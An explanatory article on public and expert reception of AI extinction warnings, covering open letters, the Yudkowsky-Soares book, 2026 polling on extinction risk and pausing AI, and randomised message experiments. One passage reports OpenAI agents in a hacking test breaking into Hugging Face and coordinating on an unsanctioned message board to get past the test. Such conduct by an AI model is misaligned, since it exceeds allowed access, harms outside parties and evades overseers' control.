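# How the public and experts receive warnings that AI could cause human extinction

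## The messages, the audiences and the dispute over tone

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and company heads have warned the public about this risk in open letters, a bestselling book, press interviews and social media posts. An extinction message is any public text, image, talk or video whose main claim is that AI may cause human extinction. The people who send these messages disagree about how blunt and how simple to be, and whether to joke. Each side thinks its own approach works better on the public, and pollsters and social scientists have begun to collect evidence on the question.

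People who warn of extinction expect companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that does not yet exist and would outperform humans at nearly every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that sufficiently smart AIs would develop their own goals, come into conflict with people over them, and win. Some surveys also cover an outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Other AI researchers dispute the claim. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in 2023 that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, in part because AI depends on people for its energy, raw materials and chips.

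### The public warnings, 2023 to 2026

The recent run of warnings began in March 2023 with a letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and gathered 31,810 signatures. The letter does not contain the word "extinction", but it asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. The temporary pause it demanded is stricter than a slowdown but milder than a permanent ban, and the public does not treat these demands alike. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans in September 2026 wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

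On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. It says that mitigating this risk "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. CAIS explained in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology also signed. Meta's leaders did not sign, as CAIS noted in its *AI Extinction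 Statement Press Release* (2023).

The statement has also been used as a survey question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put it word for word to an audience at Harvard, and they cite two earlier surveys with the same wording, one of American voters and one of Harvard undergraduates. Suspicion of the signatories dates from the day the statement appeared, when the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy.

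Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, state the warning in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which went on sale on 16 September 2025. To support the launch, MIRI provided discussion questions and offered reading groups help, possibly including free copies (*“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, 2025). That autumn the Future of Life Institute also opened a new statement for signature, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. In January 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-level damage (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

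The warnings of September 2026 drew on an incident from July. During a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents were responsible and called the incident "unprecedented", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). The research institute METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board while trying to work out how to get past the test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The incident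 gave speakers a concrete case of AI agents doing something their makers had not wanted, though a computer break-in is far from human extinction.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automated development of AI. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in early September that the time "calls for extreme caution" and that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's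 research on alignment (making AI do what its makers intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Coxon and Hubinger were both warning about future systems. Coxon told CNN that "Right now there's no risk of extinction", as quoted in the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, and Hubinger called the risk from present models low. But much of the audience heard the warning second-hand, and details changed in the retelling. The summary above The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes the 10% estimate to Anthropic, while the article itself correctly attributes it to Hubinger personally.

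### Who speaks, and to whom

Campaign groups such as CAIS, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI exist partly to spread the warning. Researchers speak as experts, sometimes about their own employer. Executives warn of the danger from technology that their own firms are building. Online creators turn these warnings into memes and short videos, often for people who don't read long essays.

People hear the same warning differently depending on who gives it. At a conference in 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* treats the remark as ill-advised if he meant it as a joke. It would pass for gallows humour from a campaigner, but Altman went on to run one of the companies, which invites the question of whether the remark was marketing. Coxon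 evidently saw this problem. He wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt" and told reporters that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

The audiences differ at least as much as the messages. Coxon ended his thread by appealing to researchers at the AI companies, while MIRI courted reading groups. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". A post on X reaches all these people at once, including those new to the argument and those who have rejected it for years.

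### Simplification, humour and condescension

Scott Alexander describes the dispute over tone in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, an essay on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Incrementalists think a moderate manner preserves good relations with academia, industry and government, while MIRI's members think the public is sick of hedged, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if somebody stated the case clearly. Alexander observes that both camps hold their positions sincerely and also happen to think them better publicity. Coxon criticizes the moderate manner, writing that executives and senior researchers phrase things to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Richards and colleagues, who are outside the movement, grant that talk of rogue AI draws attention to safety but worry that such an emotive issue may backfire.

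Three features of manner get mixed up in this quarrel. An invented sentence for each will keep them apart.

Simplification leaves out steps, qualifications or technical terms, as in "Companies are building machines smarter than we are, and nobody knows how to control them." Humour presents the danger in a way meant to amuse, as in "The good news is that AI will do your tax return; the bad news is that it will be the last one." A message is condescending when the audience takes its manner to imply that they are ignorant or unable to follow the real argument, as in "The details would only confuse you, so just remember that very clever people are frightened."

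A message can be simple without being condescending. The publisher's text for the book includes the line "The technology may be complex, but the facts are simple", which a reader can take as an invitation to judge for herself. A long technical lecture can be more condescending than a slogan. Jokes don't always simplify the subject either. Programmers joke about an AI that follows its instructions literally and defeats their purpose, but these jokes are lost on anyone who doesn't already know the problem. A short message can also use difficult words, as the CAIS statement does with "mitigating" and "societal-scale" in its single sentence.

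An editor can count the technical terms in a text and can usually spot the jokes, but whether the text is condescending depends on how its audience takes it, so researchers have to ask the audience. A joke risks message discounting, in which people like and understand a message but set it aside as "only a joke". Condescension may instead provoke reactance, the resistance that arises when people feel that someone is telling them what to think or do.

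### Five meanings of reception

Saying that a message "works" or "backfires" explains little unless we also say what it changed. "Reception" covers at least five things, and a researcher would measure each with a different question.

| Meaning | What it covers | How one might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Whether people think the claim true, or how probable they think it | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction?" |
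| Concern | How much it worries them | "How worried are you about this?" |
| Salience | How high it ranks among the problems they think important | "What are the most important problems facing the country?" |
| Action | What they do about it | Petitions signed, letters to politicians, donations, changes of job |
| Trust in the speaker | Whether they think the speaker honest and competent | "Does this person believe what they are saying?" |

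A single message can raise people's estimate of the danger and lower their trust in the speaker. Suppose a company head says on television that his own product might kill everyone. A viewer may think he ought to know. She may also wonder why he keeps building it, a reaction Coxon described in his thread as "a common response". After reading the September posts, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was "shocked", and also that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

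People's actions also don't always match their beliefs about AI risk. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, starts from an October 2025 survey in which just over half of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while most chatbot users found chatbots helpful. A person can fear a future superintelligence and still see no point in giving up the present tool, so this is less puzzling than the essay suggests. Salience may explain more, since someone who accepts a real chance of extinction may still worry about it less than the rent. Messages can also have purposes beyond the five meanings. CAIS said in its preamble that it aimed to open up discussion and make it widely known that a growing number of experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously.

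### What each kind of study can establish

Pollsters estimate how many people in a population would give a particular answer to a question at a given time. In a random sample of about 1,000, chance alone can move a result near 50% by some three points either way, and wording can move it much further. People who agree with the CAIS sentence are saying that the risk deserves priority, but they may hold different views of how likely extinction is. Pollsters also cannot tell from their figures which message, if any, produced an opinion, because between two polls respondents may have seen a dozen warnings, started using a chatbot and read about Hugging Face.

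Researchers measure a message's effect by comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not. In a randomised experiment, people are assigned by chance to read the extinction message, or to read something else or nothing, so that apart from chance differences the groups differ only in what they read. If 46% of the first group and 40% of the second then call AI a serious threat, the best estimate is that the message added six percentage points. That estimate applies to one text and one comparison, often among paid volunteers who answer minutes after reading. It may be a poor guide to the effect of a video half-watched on a bus, or to opinions a month later. The average effect can also be near zero because a message persuades some people and repels others.

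Ranking tests measure only how compelling people find messages compared with one another. In the most common form, MaxDiff, people see small sets of messages and pick the most and least compelling in each. Researchers use these choices to calculate a score for every message. Because the scores are relative, the top message may still be too weak to persuade anyone. The scores also depend on what people say they find compelling, and people may be poor judges of what changes their minds.

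The survey by Kestin and Soares was an uncontrolled before-and-after study, which asks the same people the same questions before and after an event, with no comparison group. About 180 people came to a talk on the book at Harvard in March 2026, and 89 of them completed the survey both times. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Little else can have happened to these people in the intervening hour, so something about the event very probably changed their answers. It could have been the argument or, as Kestin and Soares themselves note, a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. Kestin, who moderated, also presented counterarguments, so the change cannot measure the effect of an extinction message on its own. The audience had chosen to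 attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of them are missing from the matched results. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

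## Polls on extinction risk and on pausing or slowing AI

In the five weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026, at least six polling teams asked American adults about the dangers of AI. In one poll, a third of adults saw a high risk of human extinction, while in another, nearly three quarters were concerned about human survival. Support for restraint ranged from 30% who wanted companies to stop building powerful systems for now to 64% who thought AI was developing too fast. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much within a month. The pollsters asked different questions, so their figures can be interpreted only alongside the wording.

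### How many Americans think AI could kill everyone

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September and asked how great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% answered that it was "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, the figure that most people saw. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes all of these respondents as afraid, although a person who calls the risk moderate may not fear it.

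Quinnipiac University did ask about emotion, and its figure is higher. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Because the question includes the words "could" and "potentially", someone who thinks the outcome improbable can still be somewhat concerned that it is possible.

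ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October and asked them to rate a series of risks from the growth of AI. A third (33%) saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Ipsos uses probability sampling for this panel, which is less likely than open sign-up to attract people who already care about a subject. Politico's figure of 63% is higher because it includes everyone who answered "moderate"; 37% answered "significant" or "almost certain". The two scales are not identical, but in both polls roughly a third of Americans put the risk above the middle of the scale.

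Pollsters get even lower figures when they ask whether extinction is likely or certain. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In the same week, at the end of May and start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) asked people whether they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. This is the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, though YouGov didn't tell people whose claim it was. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. YouGov concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat, but this doesn't follow, because a person can reject the claim that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone and still think that it might.

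Polls can therefore report the same opinion as concern about extinction or as doubt that it is likely, depending on the question. Someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at 15% would presumably tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell Politico that the risk is moderate or significant. If The Argument asked her whether extinction is likely, she could honestly answer no, and she would have to disagree with Yudkowsky's sentence.

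Polls also differ in the time frame they ask about. Politico's question had no deadline, so people could count a danger they expect two centuries from now. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and asked separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

When polls let people compare extinction with other dangers, extinction usually ranks lower. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% of greater economic inequality, compared with 33% for extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so, even though the Hugging Face break-in had been in the news for two months. CBS News, which polled 2,051 adults with YouGov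 from 16 to 18 September, also found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes from a list, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. People who hear that AI could cause extinction already have other possible causes in mind, and the CAIS statement adds AI to two of them, pandemics and nuclear war.

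### Pause, slow, stop and "too fast"

Four of the autumn polls have public figures for a question about the speed of AI development. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online in the four days to 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed people from 24 to 28 September, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026). The share of undecided people in the Politico survey comes from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Respondents had the following choices.

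| Poll | What people chose between | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | The Express Tribune, The Blaze |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer | The Straits Times |
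| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, under 10% too slow | Pointer |
| Quinnipiac | Four options for what US companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University |

People who say AI is developing "too fast" are judging its pace, not necessarily endorsing a policy. A person may hold this view and still oppose a slowdown because China would not join it. Reporters tend to miss this distinction. Pointer writes that 70% of people under 30 "think the technology should be slowed", but they had told AP-NORC that it is developing too fast. "Too fast" is also the easiest of the four answers to give, because hardly anyone takes the opposite view. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly"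 and 2% "too slowly" in a February survey. YouGov's figures in the spring were 65% and 1%.

The Politico question ties each answer to a reason. To choose the pause, respondents had to accept that AI is already "good enough", which some supporters of a pause might deny. The question also left out the middle position of slowing down, which 47% chose in the Quinnipiac poll, while only 30% wanted companies to stop for the time being. Quinnipiac's 30% and Politico's 48% could still describe the same public. If everyone who chose "stop" would also choose a pause, reaching 48% would take another 18 points, or fewer than two in five of the people who would rather slow down. This is only an illustration, since the samples and the rest of the wording differ.

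Polls also use "stop" in two senses. Quinnipiac asks about stopping until the safety of the systems can be evaluated, which is a conditional pause. CBS News reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, which would be a permanent ban. Most people in that poll also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. That view is consistent with wanting a general slowdown if it applies to both countries, but pollsters rarely ask about that condition. Campaigners who cite public support for slowing down therefore can't assume that it would extend to a slowdown by the United States alone.

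Support for a pause also depends on whether undecided people are counted. In the Politico survey, 48% wanted a pause and 22% answered "don't know". Leaving out the undecided raises support to about 61% (48 out of 79). A campaigner can write that 61% of people with an opinion support a pause, while an opponent can write that support falls short of a majority, and both are correct. The same calculation raises the Reuters/Ipsos figure from 55% to about 81%. It assumes that undecided people would divide like everyone else if pressed, but there is no evidence that they would. In the Politico survey, 16% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 13% of those who voted for Kamala Harris didn't know, so the undecided were disproportionately people who had voted for neither. They may pay little attention to politics and have no opinion to give even if pressed.

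Pollsters can also remove the undecided by offering only two answers. In December 2025 Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Six weeks later, in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), the same polling firms asked another thousand voters how fast the use of AI is moving, and 6 in 10 said too fast. With the same firms, similar samples and little time between the polls, the most likely explanation for the 20-point difference is the wording, since it is hard to reject an approach described as "careful". A question in the 2025 Axios Harris poll had the same flaw, because it tied speed to mistakes, which few people would defend. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*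 (2025), 77% preferred companies to get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23% preferred speed despite mistakes.

Telling people about a drawback does not always reduce support. Quinnipiac told people that independent safety standards might slow development, and 86% still wanted to require companies to meet them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the world, while 23% chose staying ahead. Americans appear more willing to accept delay as a result of safety measures than to support it as a goal. A pause is the least popular of the common demands, but its supporters still outnumber opponents by about three to two.

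### Party, age and sex

In 2023 Republicans were, if anything, more worried than Democrats. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that May found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). Business Insider reported that 70% of 2020 Trump voters held this view, compared with 60% of Biden voters. Three years later the Politico poll found the reverse, with 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity.

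Answers to a question that YouGov has repeated suggest that this reversal is not an accident of the two questions' different wording. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

One possible explanation is that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and people often adopt the views of politicians they like and reject the views of those they dislike. But liberals have also had other reasons to turn against AI, such as data centres and AI companies' closeness to the administration, and no pollster has measured these influences separately.

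Democrats and Republicans are still close on some questions. In the Politico poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, while 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters called the risk significant. A pause had the support of 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. The gaps are wider in the ABC poll, where 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and in the AP-NORC poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A CBS News poll conducted in the same month found that views did not closely follow partisanship or age. Extinction warnings are not yet identified with one party, though they are closer to it than they were in 2023.

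Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more worried about AI. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 said "too fast", compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. In the ABC poll, 65% of the under-30s thought AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or more. In the Fox poll of January, however, voters over 65 were more likely than younger voters to say that things were moving too fast. In the Axios Harris poll of 2025, 91% of baby boomers wanted caution, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials.

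Some of this may reflect a real change among the young. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' attitudes worsened most. In the Fox series, the share of voters under 30 who were extremely or very worried rose by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points for all voters. But chance also plays a part. Voters under 30 were more inclined to caution than older voters in Fox's December poll and less inclined in its January poll, and opinions don't change that much in six weeks. Only about 200 people in a sample of 1,000 are under 30, so the result for that group can be off by about seven points.

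Women were more cautious than men in both Fox polls, but the questions were about the speed of AI development, so the gap does not show that women are more likely than men to expect extinction.

### Trust in the people who build AI

Most Americans distrust AI companies, and did before the warnings of 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 82% of 1,001 Americans polled in July 2023 did not trust the companies to regulate themselves. YouGov conducted the poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a late-2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, in which 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety adequate priority. Both sponsors wanted such results,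 but pollsters that don't campaign on the issue have found similar distrust. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 3% of adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none.

Despite this distrust, about half of Americans in the Politico poll said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said that the warnings are marketing to make AI products look more powerful or important.

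People evidently judge sincerity and trustworthiness separately. If both polls describe the same population, at least about 24% of Americans believe the executives' warnings are sincere but have little or no trust in the executives, because the two groups, 74% and 50%, add up to 124%. These people may well think that executives who fear their own product but keep selling it are honest but reckless. Some people have suspected a marketing ploy since the day the CAIS statement was released. Only one in four hold this view, but that is enough for it to be common in replies to online posts.

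Distrust of AI companies does not lead people to trust politicians instead. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. A speaker who asks the public to demand regulation is therefore asking them to rely on politicians, whom many of them also doubt.

### How high AI ranks among people's worries

Many more people accept the danger than treat it as urgent. In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues most important to them. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, only about one in fourteen of those who expect extinction named it. Jain's title says that the rest "don't care", which is too strong, since they could name only two issues.

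An October finding seems to contradict this. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fears of AI reached the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's yearly survey of what frightens Americans. AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. But the Chapman researchers measured how frightened people were of each item, and people can fear many things at once, whereas The Argument's voters had to leave most issues out. The AI fears that ranked highest were also about politics and the economy. Fears that AI would harm the environment, replace workers or damage personal relationships ranked lower.

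AI had also ranked low among public concerns outside the United States a year earlier. In June 2025, Seismic, a group that researches public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found AI low among the problems that concerned them. It is uncertain whether September 2026 changed this, because both The Argument and Chapman collected their answers in the spring, before Coxon resigned and before the Hugging Face incident. The best later evidence is a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That is a large audience for a story about technology policy, but people can follow a story without thinking it is about the country's main problem.

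Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed for its poll, shows how the two can coexist. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, he says people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody, but his main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. About the larger danger he says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Low salience could therefore reflect helplessness as easily as indifference, and the two call for different messages. People who feel helpless need something they can do, and a more frightening account of the danger could make matters worse.

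### The public, experts and other countries

On average, the public is more alarmed about AI than experts are. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) compared US registered voters with AI experts and found that the voters considered AI risks more likely and more harmful, and preferred slower development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly wrote that the AI Policy Institute's poll in 2023 appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion".

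This comparison doesn't settle whether the public or the experts are right. Experts know more about the systems, but many of them earn their living building them. The experts the public hears from, such as those who sign open letters, are mostly more alarmed than the average expert, so listeners may overestimate how much experts agree. The comparison does weaken the case for simplifying warnings on the grounds that the public cannot grasp the danger, because on these ratings the public already thinks AI is more dangerous than the average expert does.

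Americans may not be typical. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a study published in February 2023 by KPMG, the accounting firm, which found that 71% of people across 17 countries believed AI regulation was necessary. But people can want regulation because of privacy, fraud or jobs, so this figure does not show what people in other countries think about extinction.

### Changes since 2023, and what caused them

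Polls can be safely compared over time only when a pollster repeats the same question. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, about three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. That result can't be compared with Politico's 63% in 2026, because it is easier to agree that AI "could eventually pose a threat" than that there is a moderate risk of destruction. The 2023 poll also found 72% in favour of slowing AI down and 8% in favour of speeding it up, but these figures can't be compared with Reuters/Ipsos's 55% and 13% either.

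YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction. It asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". When YouGov first asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The combined share fell from 46% to 43% by November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and to 36% by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs). It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

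The fall from 46% to 36% is too large to be due to chance. The rise in the spring of 2025 is less certain, since the June poll has a margin of error of about four points, the March poll presumably has a similar one, and two such polls can differ by nearly six points by chance. The September 2026 figures for liberals and conservatives suggest a further rise, unless moderates moved strongly in the opposite direction. The March 2026 YouGov poll, which found 41% concerned about the end of the human race, does not belong in the series because it asked about "a technology", which could mean a bomb or a virus.

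Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked a broader question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and then barely moved: 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. General concern stayed level while YouGov's measure of extinction worry fell by ten points and partly recovered. The people who are concerned about AI in daily life are therefore not simply the same people who fear that it will kill everyone, and a change in one measure is a poor guide to changes in the other.

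Warnings about extinction may not have caused the jump in Pew's series between December 2022 and early August 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the CAIS statement both appeared in those eight months, but in the same period millions of people first tried ChatGPT, teachers began to catch pupils using it, and newspapers speculated about which jobs would go. Any of these could have raised concern about AI "in daily life", a phrase that fits homework and jobs better than extinction. If the extinction messages of 2023 had a lasting effect on belief in the danger itself, YouGov's measure should have held up in the following year, but it fell.

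Evidence from 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. That poll came before Coxon's post, the Hugging Face break-in and the executives' calls for a slowdown. In September, after all of them, the figure was 53%. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the margin of error.

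The lack of change on these questions doesn't show that the public was unmoved by the most prominent month of warnings so far, because the questions ask about AI's effect on daily life now. Someone could become convinced that superintelligence might kill everyone without changing her answer. YouGov's extinction question is a better test, and on it concern among liberals rose by 19 points. But the two polls were three years apart, and in that time liberals also saw Trump return to office, data centres spread and AI tools enter their workplaces, so the rise may not be due to the warnings.

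Reuters/Ipsos could also compare the 69% who had followed the slowdown news with everyone else. If the followers were more worried, the news might have worried them, or they might have followed it because they were already worried. The second possibility is serious because at the end of 2024, long before the September warnings, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults.

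## Randomised experiments on exposure to extinction messages

Several research teams have run randomised experiments on how extinction messages affect readers. In the largest experiments, people who read about an AI catastrophe thought AI was somewhat more capable of causing one, and there was no consistent sign that they cared less about present harms. There is much less evidence on whether such warnings lead people to act.

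### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three experiments with 10,800 different people, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

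In each experiment, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about existential risks, meaning AI that escapes human control with catastrophic results. A second group read five about immediate risks, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A third group read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

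Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The February experiment asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people were mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, so they asked about these two separately in May and about all three in June.

The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. P is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. With the 69 hypotheses registered in advance, three or four tests would fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so Hoes and Gilardi also calculated a stricter P, adjusted for the number of tests.

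| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
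| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step and the rest not moving. That is a noticeable change for five headlines. The effect on the ten-point scale was 0.31, which is smaller relative to the scale's length and could easily be due to chance, given the number of tests. The evidence that the headlines changed people's minds is therefore good on the five-point scale but weak on the ten-point scale.

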